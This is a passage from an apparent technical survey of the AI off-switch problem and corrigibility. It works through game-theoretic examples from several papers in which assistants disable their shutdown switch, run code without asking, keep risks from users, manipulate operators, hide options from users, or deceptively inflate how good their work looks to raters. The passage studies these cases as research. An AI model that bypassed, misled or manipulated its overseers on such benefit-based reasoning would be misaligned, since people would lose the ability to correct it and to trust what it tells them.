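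Any safety method can fail if it is built wrongly, but Carey argues that a hard-coded shutdown requires less to be right. It depends on one small module that engineers could check, whereas the uncertainty approach depends on the whole prior and the whole reward function. To be safe against any mistake, the assistant would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and reasoning over all possible worlds and values is computationally infeasible. Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". However, the same paper's example of the machine that steers round its switch is a reason not to rely on the button alone.

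Partial checks help only against the faults they detect. Milli and colleagues propose that the assistant follow every order at first, then test whether its model of the human predicts those orders accurately. Carey objects that a system protected against some kinds of error remains incorrigible with respect to the others.

A designer might deliberately misspecify the assistant's model of the human by making it believe that she never errs. This would restore deference, because the theorem depends on how reliable the assistant believes she is, not on how reliable she actually is. But the assistant would then treat each mistaken approval as proof that the action was good, and would plan accordingly. Neth doubts that such an assistant would be useful at all, because many tasks require an accurate picture of human psychology. His example is Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate with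 and betray one another.

### Other ways of making decisions

Neth also questions the assumptions that the assistant maximises expected utility and that it is certain it will update its beliefs by *conditionalisation*, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence.

An AI assistant is not guaranteed to maximise expected utility or to update by conditionalisation. Some decision theories let an agent give extra weight to the worst that could happen, and such an agent may turn down free information because it could be misleading. Others let an agent use ranges of probabilities when it lacks the evidence for precise ones, and this too can lead it to turn down free information. Conditionalisation takes so much computation that a real system could at best approximate it. Neth has shown elsewhere that if an agent gives any probability at all to updating wrongly, maximising expected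 utility sometimes requires it to refuse free information.

This objection applies when the assistant hears the human's answer and then makes its own decision. If her answer instead takes effect automatically and she never errs, waiting yields the larger of *U* and zero in every possible case. A cautious agent would then still wait, and so would one that doubts its own updating, since it has no updating to do. Neth draws the same distinction, locating the threat in misleading answers when they take effect automatically and in the assistant's reluctance to learn when they don't.

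Even an assistant that wants to learn can refuse to defer. If Alice's answer misleads Rob 2% of the time, deferring to her is worth about 39.7, slightly less than the 40 from booking at once. Hearing her answer and remaining free to choose is also worth 40, because he would book whatever she said. After a refusal, he would still expect the booking to be worth about +2.8.

Neth concludes that anyone who wants to prove an AI beneficial faces a dilemma. They can prove interesting theorems from strong assumptions about how the AI reasons, but those assumptions may not describe any system that people build, while weaker assumptions cover more systems but leave little that can be proved. He thinks some intermediate set of assumptions might work, but that too little is known about future AI agents to say.

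The human may also depart from the standard theory. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* describes a woman choosing between her usual risotto recipe and a new one. She can tell which she prefers only if their values to her differ by more than some margin. If the difference is within that margin, asking her has two possible payoffs instead of one. A robot that knows her tastes exactly then does better not to ask. If the robot is uncertain about her tastes, its choice depends on whether it compares options by their worst possible payoff or their best.

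The paper also covers a human with several goals that she cannot combine into one, such as taste and health. If she is rational and the robot is uncertain, no other move is better than waiting on every goal. This is weaker than the original theorem, under which waiting is best. When one move is better for taste and another for health, this comparison does not determine which the robot should choose. The paper predicts, but does not prove, that robots will defer more often in such cases, because several utility functions are harder to learn than one.

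### When the goal is settled

Like the coffee robot, an assistant that has stopped learning from interventions can only lose by being switched off. *The Veto Variable* generalises the example. Suppose people override an agent with probability *v*, and an override sets its goal back by *L* on average. The agent then expects to lose *vL*. This holds for any goal that takes time and requires the agent to keep running with the goal unchanged.

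The paper calls a goal *settled* when the agent gives overrides no corrective value, which is a stricter condition than certainty about the goal. A coffee robot that is sure it should fetch coffee may also know that it often takes a wrong turning. If it expects people to stop it when that happens, being overridden can raise its expected chances of success instead of lowering them. Override has only downsides for an agent if the agent expects it neither to teach it anything about its goal nor to correct any of its mistakes.

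The paper concedes that the claim is close to true by definition under these conditions. The claim also establishes only the direction of the incentive. An agent gains by reducing the chance of an override only if it can do so in a way that sacrifices less benefit than it recovers, and the paper does not estimate how often it can.

How many AI systems have settled goals is an open question. The paper conjectures that most do, because current training methods adjust a system's behaviour to a fixed reward signal without building in uncertainty about the objective. But it also notes that when people train a system by rating its outputs, they are largely catching its mistakes, which could teach it to expect useful correction.

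## Policies that do good and disable the switch

An assistant can disable its off switch and still benefit the human, even if both of them reason perfectly and share the same goal. Nayebi proves that expected benefit and corrigibility are logically independent, so a policy can have either one without the other. In this proof, a policy is corrigible if it meets the conditions of Soares and colleagues, except the one on successors, which has no role in a single-round game.

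### The independence result

Nayebi proves each direction with a small example. In the first, the assistant described earlier always waits, and its overseer approves everything, including an action worth −2. The assistant is corrigible, but the human ends up worse off. In the second, the action is always worth a small positive amount ε and shutdown is worth zero. The assistant says nothing, disables the switch and acts. The human gains ε, so the policy is beneficial, but she has no say and learns nothing.

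The silent assistant passes any test based on benefit. Its policy earns ε, which is above the threshold of zero, and it maximises benefit because no policy in this game can earn more. An assistant that waits can also earn ε, because the action always helps and a sensible human will approve it. An objective based on benefit therefore does not rule out the policy that disables the switch, but it gives the assistant no reason to prefer that policy either.

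A designer could break the tie by telling the assistant to wait whenever waiting is at least as good as anything else. But if asking burdens the human at all, or there is any chance she will refuse by mistake, waiting is worth less than ε and the rule no longer applies.

In the example with the careless overseer, the problem is her approval, because an assistant that always defers can do only as much good as the human's decisions allow.

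In both examples the action has the same value in every state of the world, so neither party has information that the other needs. Garber and colleagues provide a stronger objection to relying on benefit. They construct a game in which bypassing the switch earns strictly more than waiting, even though the human reasons perfectly.

### The File Deletion Game

A user wants to delete some files, and her assistant has code that might do it. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. The assistant can run the code at once, ask her whether to run it, or drop the task, which is worth zero. Garber and colleagues give running the code these values:

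| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code on the newer system just fails to delete the files. All four combinations are equally likely.

Suppose that the assistant always asks, and that its question reveals nothing about the code. A user on version 1.0 works out that the code is equally likely to be worth +3 or −5, an average of −1, so she refuses. A user on version 2.0 expects an average of +2, so she agrees. The code runs only on version 2.0, and the expected benefit is

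(0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1

Now suppose that the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user answers as before, refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0. The expected benefit is

(3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 7/4

Every other pair of policies has a lower expected benefit. That benefit is 5/4 if the assistant drops legacy code and asks about modern code, and 1/2 if the assistant runs everything without asking.

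Always asking does worse because the user's answers about legacy code are wrong on both versions. She refuses it on version 1.0, where it would have worked, and allows it on version 2.0, where it fails. She has to give one answer for both kinds of code, and she does best by choosing the answer that suits modern code, where more is at stake. The assistant can see when the code is legacy, so it can tell when her answer will be no use.

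The user here decides rationally, as the original theorem requires, but neither she nor the assistant knows what the action is worth unless they combine what they know.

They can't combine it because of an odd restriction in the game: the assistant can ask for permission but can't say what it wants to run. If it can report the code type, it can defer every time and do better than before. The user then allows legacy code on version 1.0 and modern code on version 2.0, and refuses the rest:

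(3 + 0 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 2

No policy can beat this, since the code runs in exactly the cases where it helps.

Even so, an objective based on benefit doesn't single out this arrangement. If the user mentions her version when she makes the request, the assistant can run compatible code and drop incompatible code without ever asking, which is also worth 2. The time a question takes can again break the tie. It can also lead the assistant to bypass her again when she doesn't mention her version. Suppose each question takes up time worth *c* to her. Always asking and reporting the code type is then worth 2 − *c*, while asking only about modern code is worth 7/4 − *c*/2, because modern code comes up half the time. Once *c* exceeds 1/2, the assistant goes back to running legacy code without asking.

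### When one party knows everything the other knows

In the File Deletion Game, each party has private information. Matters are simpler when one party's knowledge includes the other's. Garber and colleagues call a party's observations *redundant* if they add nothing to what the other party's observations already reveal about the state of the world. They prove two results:

- If the assistant's observations are redundant, there is a best pair of policies in which the assistant always waits.
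- If the human's observations are redundant, there is a best pair in which the assistant never waits.

If the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, she can work out for herself the decision that any pair of policies would have reached, or one just as good on average, so leaving every decision to her loses nothing. Likewise, if the assistant knows everything relevant that she knows, leaving every decision to the assistant loses nothing. Neither party has to know the full state of the world. In the original off-switch game, the assistant's observations are redundant.

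A person usually knows more about her own preferences than her assistant does, so her observations are seldom redundant. They could become redundant if the assistant learned her preferences thoroughly and also had better access to the facts. The problem of fully updated deference would then arise again, even with a user who never made mistakes, because an assistant that maximises expected benefit would have no need to consult her.

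However, the results show only that some best pair of policies has this form. A well-informed assistant could achieve the same expected benefit by telling the user everything it has observed and then waiting. More generally, if either party can pass on all of its observations, the other can make every decision without reducing the expected benefit. The difficulty is greatest when the assistant knows far more than it can explain. *The Oversight Game* (2025), which models when a human with limited capacity for oversight should step in, describes the work of Garber and colleagues as directly relevant to oversight across gaps in capability.

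### How better information can reduce deference

Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information, or the assistant less, does not always make the assistant defer more, although these two results suggest it would. They illustrate the case of a better-informed human with a variant of the File Deletion Game that has three versions of the operating system and two types of code, A and B. All six combinations are equally likely, and the assistant sees the code type.

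| User's system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the user can see only the first digit of her version number. If it is a 1, she might have either of the older versions. Type A code is then worth −0.5 on average and type B code −1, so she refuses both types. If it is a 2, she agrees.

If she can see the full version number, she still refuses on version 1.0, where the two types average −2, but she now agrees on version 1.1, where they average +0.5. The next table gives the total value of each move by the assistant across the three versions.

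| Assistant's move | User sees the first digit | User sees the full number |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about type A | 3 | 1 |
| Run type A unasked | 2 | 2 |
| Ask about type B | 3 | 6 |
| Run type B unasked | 1 | 1 |

When the user sees only the first digit, the assistant does better to ask about both types, and the expected benefit is (3 + 3) / 6 = 1. When she sees the full number, it does best to ask about type B and run type A without asking, which gives an expected benefit of (2 + 6) / 6 = 4/3. The assistant asks half as often in this case, although the user knows more.

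Her extra knowledge makes her answers about type B much better but her answers about type A worse. With only the first digit, she refused type A code on both older versions, which was right on balance because the code gains 1 on version 1.0 and loses 2 on version 1.1. With the full number, she refuses it on 1.0 and allows it on 1.1, which is the wrong answer on both. She accepts this loss because the gain on type B is larger. The assistant can get that gain without the loss by not asking her about type A.

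If both parties use the best pair of policies, more information never lowers the expected benefit, but it changes which sets of cases they can pick out. With the full version number, they can run the code in every case except the one worth −5, and doing so requires the assistant to ask less. In other games, the best set that new information makes available requires the assistant to ask more.

An assistant that knows less can also defer less. In another example, Garber and colleagues describe an assistant that fixes bugs for a programmer, who knows whether she is a novice or an expert. Its help is worth +2, +3 or +4 to a novice with few, some or many bugs, and −4, −1 or +2 to an expert. An assistant that can count the bugs asks when there are few or some, and goes ahead when there are many, because then even an expert gains. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are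 few. Asking in the other two cases would let an expert refuse, and she would avoid a loss of 1 when she has some bugs but give up a gain of 2 when she has many. Being unable to tell these cases apart lowers the expected benefit from 11/6 to 5/3, and the assistant asks in a third of cases instead of two thirds.

Communication can have the same effect if the channel is too narrow. Suppose that an assistant may be in any of three situations, two of them rare and one common. If it can send no messages, its best policy is to ask in all three. If it can send either of two messages, it can use them to tell the human which of the rare situations it is in. It then acts unasked in the common one, because sharing a message between two situations would make her answers worse. If each rare situation has probability *p*, the assistant asks with probability 2*p*, which can be as small as one likes. With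 three messages it can name every situation, and always asking is a best policy again. (With the payoffs that Garber and colleagues print for two messages, always asking actually ties with acting in the common situation. Raising one of the common situation's payoffs by half breaks the tie and gives the result they state.)

Restricting the human's messages can also reduce deference. In another example, the assistant asks in two fifths of cases when the human can send one of two messages before it moves. Without those messages, it asks in only one fifth of cases, and the expected benefit falls from 1.3 to 1.

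A designer who gives the user more information or the assistant less, hoping to encourage deference, may therefore reduce it. Nayebi's remedy, which ranks deference above benefit, avoids these reversals. Garber and colleagues leave open whether such cases are common in practice. The payoffs are hand-picked, and small changes to them would remove some of the reversals. But the mechanism behind the File Deletion Game and its variant seems ordinary. The user gives one answer to several kinds of proposal that she can't tell apart but the assistant can.

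### What the human infers from a question

Under the best policies in the File Deletion Game, the assistant asks only when the code is modern, so a user who knows the policy can learn this from being asked. Garber and colleagues therefore describe waiting as implicit communication. This was not possible in earlier models because the human had all the private information, as she does in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*.

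Garber and colleagues test whether the surprising results depend on subtle coordination that real users would never manage. They model a human who draws no inference from the question and answers only from what she has observed herself. In support of this model, they cite experiments in which people who couldn't coordinate beforehand tended to reason only one or two steps ahead. Finding the best pair of policies is also computationally hard, whereas this simpler human's answers are easy to work out.

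The reversals still occur. The bypass in the File Deletion Game does too, because the user gives the same answers whether or not she infers anything. On version 1.0, she refuses whether she thinks the code might be modern or knows that it is.

With a human of this kind, better information can even reduce the expected benefit. In one example, the action is worth +1 in the first of three equally likely cases and −4 in the third. In the second case it is worth +2 or −3, depending on something that only the assistant can see. A human who can recognise only the third case refuses there and agrees otherwise, since the other two cases average +0.25. The assistant asks her when the second case would be worth +2 and switches itself off when it would be worth −3, which gives an expected benefit of 1/2. If she can also tell the first two cases apart, she refuses in the second, where the average is −0.5.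 Her refusal loses the gain of 2 and lowers the expected benefit to 1/3. An assistant that maximises her expected benefit would therefore have a reason to show her less.

A human who draws no inference may also let through a danger that the assistant has seen. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot about to take an item from a high shelf at speed. On a sound shelf this is worth +430 to the operator. The robot's sensors show that the bracket is about to give way, which makes the expected value −840. The operator can't see the bracket and puts the chance of such a fault at 30%, so she expects

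0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

She would therefore let the robot go ahead even if it asked. Asking would add a loss of 100 and change nothing, so the robot doesn't ask and carries out the dangerous retrieval. If they both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a fault, she would stop it, and the loss would be 100 instead of 840.

In Tong's model the robot can only go ahead or ask. In the off-switch game it could also drop the plan, which would prevent the accident even if the robot and the operator didn't understand each other. But the robot doesn't know how much this operator cares about safety compared with speed, so it might not be sure dropping the plan was right. Tong also analyses repeated rounds, in which the operator can learn to step in by watching what happens and noticing when the robot asks.

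### Whether a beneficial bypass is a problem

In the File Deletion Game, running legacy code unasked is by construction the best thing the assistant can do for the user. Garber and colleagues argue that there may still be reason to object, because the payoff is whatever the players act to maximise and may not capture everything the human cares about. Many formal payoff functions can't express complicated preferences.

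Suppose, for example, that the user dislikes unapproved code running on her computer, and that each such run lowers the value in the table by *d* for her. The assistant runs code without asking half of the time, so its policy is worth 7/4 − *d*/2 to her, while always asking is still worth 1. If *d* is more than 1.5, she would be better off with an assistant that always asked, but an assistant whose payoff function left out *d* would keep running code without asking.

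This reply is sound, but it concerns a proxy for benefit. If the payoff function included *d*, the assistant would ask the user whenever asking made her better off. Anyone who thinks a user should be able to stop her assistant even when stopping it is bad for her needs a reason beyond her expected benefit.

### Several assistants

When several assistants answer to one human, each has to consider what the others will do as well as what she wants. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, model two assistants that can each take one of two actions or let the human choose. They count the game as corrigible if the only *Nash equilibrium* is for both to let her choose. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of moves in which no player could do better by changing only its own. They find that when the assistants are unsure whether the best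 move for each depends on what the other does, an assistant can become more willing to accept supervision as the human becomes less rational. The reverse happens with a single assistant.

Agrawal and colleagues show that two assistants can both bypass the human when they are together, even if each would defer alone. In their example, a firm is considering two advertising campaigns. Each assistant controls one campaign and can launch it at once, wait for the marketing manager's decision, or scrap it. If only one campaign runs, the firm gets that campaign's full value, *U*₁ or *U*₂. If both run, they split the budget 40/60, and the firm gets 0.4*U*₁ + 0.6*U*₂.

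Each assistant is optimistic about its own campaign and pessimistic about the other. Its beliefs about their values are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0.48 for its own campaign and −0.48 for the other. The manager knows the true values but chooses erratically, as described earlier, with β = 1. An assistant acting alone would wait, because 0.48 is just below the Gaussian limit of 0.5.

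The table shows what each assistant expects the firm to gain, with the first assistant's estimate listed first. Both assistants have the same goal, but their estimates differ because their beliefs differ.

| | Second launches | Second waits | Second scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| First waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| First scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

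If the second assistant has scrapped its campaign, the first prefers waiting (0.49) to launching (0.48). But if both intend to wait, the first can raise its estimate from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. The second then does better to launch too, getting 0.10 instead of 0.03. Once both launch, neither gains by changing its move, and this is the only equilibrium in which the assistants don't randomise.

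If an assistant waits, the manager may run only the other campaign, which the assistant expects to do harm. Launching its own campaign prevents this. When both launch for this reason, each expects a worse result than if both had waited: −0.10 instead of 0.39 for the first assistant, and 0.10 instead of 0.40 for the second.

The outcome depends on how the campaigns' values combine. If running both were worth simply *U*₁ + *U*₂, the assistants would behave as they do alone. The erratic manager chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(value/β). When both assistants wait, the weights of her four options add up to

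1 + exp(*U*₁/β) + exp(*U*₂/β) + exp((*U*₁ + *U*₂)/β) = (1 + exp(*U*₁/β)) × (1 + exp(*U*₂/β))

Because the total splits into one factor for each campaign, her choice about one is independent of her choice about the other. Whatever the second assistant does adds the same amount to each of the first assistant's options, so it can't affect which is best. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, with additive values, any number of assistants defer as a group exactly when each would defer alone.

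For other ways of combining values, they derive a *marginal-contribution rule*. Let *f* be the value of running both campaigns. If the second assistant launches, the first will wait exactly when it would wait alone with an action worth

*z* = *f* − *U*₂

Here *z* is the difference that the first campaign makes once the second is running. If the campaigns' values are additive, *z* equals *U*₁. Suppose instead that running both campaigns brings a fixed bonus of 0.15, and that the first assistant estimates the value of its own campaign at 0.4. If the second assistant doesn't launch, the first waits, because 0.4 is below the limit of 0.5. If the second does launch, *z* averages 0.55, which is above the limit, so the first launches too.

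In the advertising example, *z* is 0.4*U*₁ + 0.6*U*₂ − *U*₂ = 0.4(*U*₁ − *U*₂). Its average is 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384. Its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 0.16 × 2 = 0.32, so the limit is 0.16. The average is more than twice the limit, so the first assistant launches. Sharing the budget makes its campaign matter less, which reduces the assistant's uncertainty faster than its expected gain, so it has less reason to consult a manager who makes mistakes.

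Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge" and report finding the same failure under many other ways of combining values. How worrying this is depends partly on the manager, because the failure requires human error, unlike the one in the File Deletion Game. If she never erred, waiting would be at least as good as any other move, whatever the other assistant did and whatever either assistant believed. The failure also requires beliefs that are hard to justify. Each assistant distrusts a campaign that it knows the other is optimistic about, yet neither revises its own estimate in response.

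The assistants also move at the same time and can't talk to each other. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that taking turns might let the first mover signal that it is willing to wait. In their example, whether this works depends on which assistant moves first. If the first assistant moves first and visibly waits, the second prefers to wait too (0.40 against 0.39), so the first assistant does best by waiting and the manager decides about both campaigns. If the second assistant moves first and waits, the first assistant launches anyway, so the second launches immediately and the manager decides about neither campaign.

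## Policies that do good by keeping the human uninformed or misled

An assistant can leave its off switch working and always ask permission, yet still largely determine whether the human presses the switch, because her decision depends on what the assistant tells her.

Suppose an assistant proposes moving a user's files to a new server. It knows of a risk that she doesn't know about, and the move is worth +2 to her on average even counting that risk. She will approve the move unless the assistant tells her about the risk, in which case she will switch it off half the time, whether or not the move would have gone well. Her expected benefit is therefore 2 if the assistant keeps quiet and 0.5 × 2 = 1 if it tells her. An assistant that maximises her expected benefit keeps quiet, although it would stop at once if she told it to.

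### When disclosure pays

Silence wins here because the user's refusals have nothing to do with how the move would turn out. Say that the average of +2 comes from a move that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6, and that once she knows about the risk she may be able to tell which it is. Let *a* be the probability that she then stops a good move, and *b* the probability that she stops a bad one. Compared with silence, disclosure changes her expected benefit by

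0.5 × 6*b* − 0.5 × 10*a* = 3*b* − 5*a*

If she refuses at random, *a* and *b* are both 1/2 and disclosure lowers her expected benefit by 1, as before. If she always judges correctly, disclosure raises it by 3, from 2 to 5. If she errs equally often in both cases, disclosure raises it as long as her error rate is below 3/8.

Overreaction, a high *a*, is the error that favours silence. A user who ignores every warning has *a* and *b* near zero, so telling her brings little gain or loss. A perfectly rational user with no information of her own would work out that the move is still worth +2 and approve it, so telling her loses nothing. Garber and colleagues prove that extra communication never lowers the expected benefit, but their proof assumes that the human responds optimally to what she hears.

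Underreaction can still lead to silence if warnings have a downside, as with Tong's warehouse robot and the failing shelf. The operator assumes a 30% chance of a fault and would step in if she put it above about 34%, so a warning she only partly believed would be enough. The robot has good reason to warn her, but it can only signal by asking a question, which she doesn't read as a warning.

### Silence, lies, distraction and persuasion

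*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) represents a situation as a list of facts. A speaker can tell the truth, lie or say nothing about each one. The paper measures deception by how far the listener's beliefs end up from the truth, so a misleading omission can count as well as a false statement. A speaker can also steer a listener without saying anything false, either through distraction, which hides an important fact among unimportant ones, or through persuasion, which changes how much weight the listener gives to facts she already has.

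The table applies all four to the server example. One user refuses at random once she knows about the risk, and the other user judges correctly.

| What the assistant does | Refuses at random | Judges correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mention the risk | 2 | 2 |
| Denies that there is a risk | 2 | 2 |
| Buries it in a report, so that she notices it a fifth of the time | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Discloses it, but talks her out of four fifths of her refusals | 1.8 | 2.6 |
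| Discloses it plainly | 1 | 5 |

The expected benefit depends on how well the user would use the information, and honesty adds no value of its own. Plain disclosure is the worst choice in the table when the user refuses at random and the best when she judges correctly, in which case the objective penalises all four kinds of steering.

A lie produces exactly as much expected benefit as silence here, but it can do harm that silence doesn't. If the assistant tells the user there is no risk, she may skip a backup she would otherwise have made. If she discovers the concealment with probability *d*, and her loss of trust then reduces her benefit by *K*, concealment is still better than candour for the user who refuses at random as long as *dK* is below 1. *K* will often be larger for a lie, which gives a benefit-maximising assistant a reason to prefer silence to lying, but not candour to silence.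 A requirement to put truthfulness above benefit would rule out the lie however much benefit it produced.

Distraction takes up the user's reading time, which the table leaves out, so an assistant that can say nothing has little reason to use it. Persuasion is harder to assess. Using sound arguments to talk someone out of a mistaken refusal seems unobjectionable, and the objective rewards it. But the objective rewards flattery or pressure equally if they work as well and do no other harm.

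Carey and Everitt imagine an agent that cures cancer while manipulating somebody into giving it more computing power. The benefit of its policy is well above a threshold of zero. Maximising benefit would rule out the manipulation only if the manipulation did net harm and the agent could provide the cure without it.

### The chatbot that inverts its instructions

Carey and Everitt's main example concerns a future chatbot, trained to maximise the time that people spend talking to it. A user may or may not value the conversation. The chatbot can first manipulate her, which changes what she asks for, and it then chooses whether to follow her request. One of its policies manipulates her so that she asks for the opposite of what she wants, and then does the opposite of what she asks:

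| What the user wants | What she asks for after manipulation | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|---|
| To continue | Shutdown | Continues |
| To stop | Continuing | Shuts down |

The chatbot disobeys every instruction, but it shuts down exactly when it should. Its policy is therefore *shutdown aligned*, Carey and Everitt's term for a policy that shuts down whenever shutdown is better given the human's information.

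They report that an honest, obedient chatbot has an expected benefit of 1/2. This figure follows if a welcome conversation is worth +1, an unwelcome one −1 and shutdown 0, with each kind of user equally likely. Manipulating the user and inverting her instructions also earns 1/2, because every user gets the same outcome as under the honest policy. An objective based on benefit therefore cannot distinguish the two policies unless the manipulation itself makes the user worse off.

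The inverting chatbot can leave the user worse off than one that always shuts down if what she wants changes. Suppose she comes to care only about being obeyed, with obedience worth +1 to her and disobedience −1. The inverting chatbot then scores −1, while one that always shuts down obeys her half the time and averages 0. Carey and Everitt use this case to show that shutdown alignment does not guarantee non-obstruction, which requires leaving her no worse off than shutdown would, even if her values had been different.

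### Decoding a distorted answer

In the chatbot example, manipulation gains nothing over honesty, but Carey and Everitt also describe a case in which it does. An operator is equally likely to prefer any of three options, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and the assistant tries to choose the one she prefers. She reports her preference accurately unless the assistant manipulates her, which moves her report up by one, with 2 wrapping round to 0. An assistant that knows this can subtract one from her report to recover her preference.

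They then consider a second model of the operator, which their text and figure caption describe differently. According to the text, she reports accurately even when manipulated, but according to the caption, manipulation changes her report in a different way. The caption must be right, because their decoding rule for this model is to add one to her report, which recovers her preference if manipulation lowers the report by one. If she reported accurately, the rule would pick the wrong option every time.

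| Policy | Assistant's model is right | Assistant's model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulate, then decode | More than 2/3 | −2/3 |
| Report honestly obtained, then obeyed | 2/3 | 2/3 |

We can reproduce these totals by making option 0 a shutdown worth 0, and making each other option worth +1 if it is what she wants and −1 if it isn't. An assistant that always chooses correctly then averages (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2/3. An assistant that decodes with the wrong model is wrong every time, but one of its three errors is a harmless shutdown, so it averages −2/3. Some small gain from the manipulation itself accounts for the "more than".

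According to Carey and Everitt, a benefit maximiser manipulates the operator under whichever model it thinks more probable. If manipulation gains little, though, the assistant would need to be much more confident than that. When manipulation adds only 0.1 if the model is right, it breaks even with honesty at about 93% confidence. The example is still serious, because an assistant may well be 93% confident and wrong. The honest policy does not depend on knowing how manipulation affects the operator, so a mistake about that cannot make it worse.

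### Interfering with what the human can see

All of these assistants influence the human through conversation. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* whether an assistant that shares all her goals would ever limit what she can observe. They call an action *observation-interfering* if another action has the same effects and the same immediate payoff but gives her strictly more information. They find three reasons the best available policy may include such actions.

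One reason for an assistant to hide information is that it knows something it can't tell the user. Suppose a user lists the available versions of CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics processors. Only some are compatible with her other software, and only the assistant can see which. It can hide entries from the list but can't send her a message. If one of four versions is compatible, a user who picks at random from the full list succeeds a quarter of the time. If the assistant hides the three incompatible versions, she always succeeds, even if she doesn't suspect that anything is missing.

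This seems to contradict Good's theorem on the value of information. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by looking at the whole policy. A user who knows that the assistant hides exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference in this broader sense. They also prove that the assistant need not hide anything if it has no private information or can tell the user everything it knows. Both results assume that the user responds optimally. They still expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people don't always understand them.

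An assistant may also mislead a user to find out what she wants. Suppose she is choosing between two machines to run a job. She cares a great deal whether a machine is built around graphics processors or ordinary ones, and slightly about who made the ordinary processors. Both machines have ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only the slight preference. The assistant can make one of them look like a graphics machine and see which she picks. Later it has to choose between the two kinds for her, and the right choice then is worth 10, against 1 for the present choice. If she is equally likely to prefer either kind, an honest display yields 1 + 5 = 6 on average, while the false one yields at least 10 because the assistant learns which kind she prefers.

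The assistant could just ask her, and Emmons and colleagues prove that free communication in both directions removes the need for the trick. They have in mind an assistant that makes so many decisions that asking about each would be a burden. Even so, asking her once which kind of machine she generally prefers would seem to settle this case.

The remaining reason is human error, which does not depend on private information. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual tells her which is better and by how much. A summary tells her only which is better, so she values that setting at 4. As described earlier, she errs more often when the options are close in value. With β = 1, she picks the worse setting 27% of the time when the gap is 1, about 2% when it is 4 and almost never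 when it is 7. The summary yields 3.93 on average and the manual 3.86, so the assistant withholds the manual.

In Emmons and colleagues' calculation, the user does worse with the manual only because it sometimes shows her that the choice hardly matters, and she then chooses carelessly. The calculation doesn't use the manual's length, though they suggest that the manual is longer and easier to misread. Surprisingly, this effect favours withholding information from people who are fairly reliable. A more erratic user, with β above about 1.3, does better with the manual, because she gains more from learning that the gap is 7 than she loses from learning that it is 1. (Here β measures how erratic she is. Emmons and colleagues use it to measure reliability, so in their terms the manual is better below about 0.77.) They prove that a sufficiently erratic human never does worse with the extra information.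 A nearly rational human does worse if the information changes only how much better the best option is, but she should have the information if it might change which option is best.

A simulation also tests the trade-off, using a shop with five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human sees the first number for every product, and the assistant sees the second for some products or none. The assistant may hide products, and the human then chooses among the rest, with an amount of error that varies between settings. In 30,000 trials per setting, hiding products never helped an assistant that saw none of the second numbers, and the more of them it saw, the more it benefited from hiding products. When the assistant saw two of the second numbers and the human chose almost at random, it did best by hiding four products, which made the choice for the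 human.

One can calculate the two extremes exactly for an assistant that knows two of the second numbers:

| Products hidden | Human chooses at random | Human always picks the best she sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

Even a human who makes no mistakes about what she sees does slightly better when the assistant hides one product, because the assistant has reason to think that product is poor. Hiding more makes too little use of what she knows. The simulated assistant cannot speak, so the result for the error-free human is about hiding a product as a substitute for telling her about it. The simulation involves no human subjects.

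Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can allow for the interference. She is less certain than she would have been without it, but her probabilities are still correct on average. That defence is sound within the model, but in practice few users know the policy of the system they are using, and the user who saw a graphics machine where there was none would have believed something false.

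### Training on ratings of what people can see

These assistants pursue the human's true benefit. Developers can't specify that benefit, so they commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare samples of a system's behaviour and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed the case where raters see only part of what the system did, so that training rewards behaviour for how good it looks to them.

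They measure how far the raters overestimate a policy's value on average, *E*⁺, and how far they underestimate it, *E*⁻. The two are linked by

apparent value − true value = *E*⁺ − *E*⁻

Suppose training produces a policy that looks better than the best one but is worse. The left side is then larger for the trained policy, so that policy must have a higher *E*⁺, a lower *E*⁻, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first *deceptive inflation*, because the policy looks better by causing more overestimation. They call the second *overjustification*, because the policy gives up real value to avoid being underrated. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next week's.

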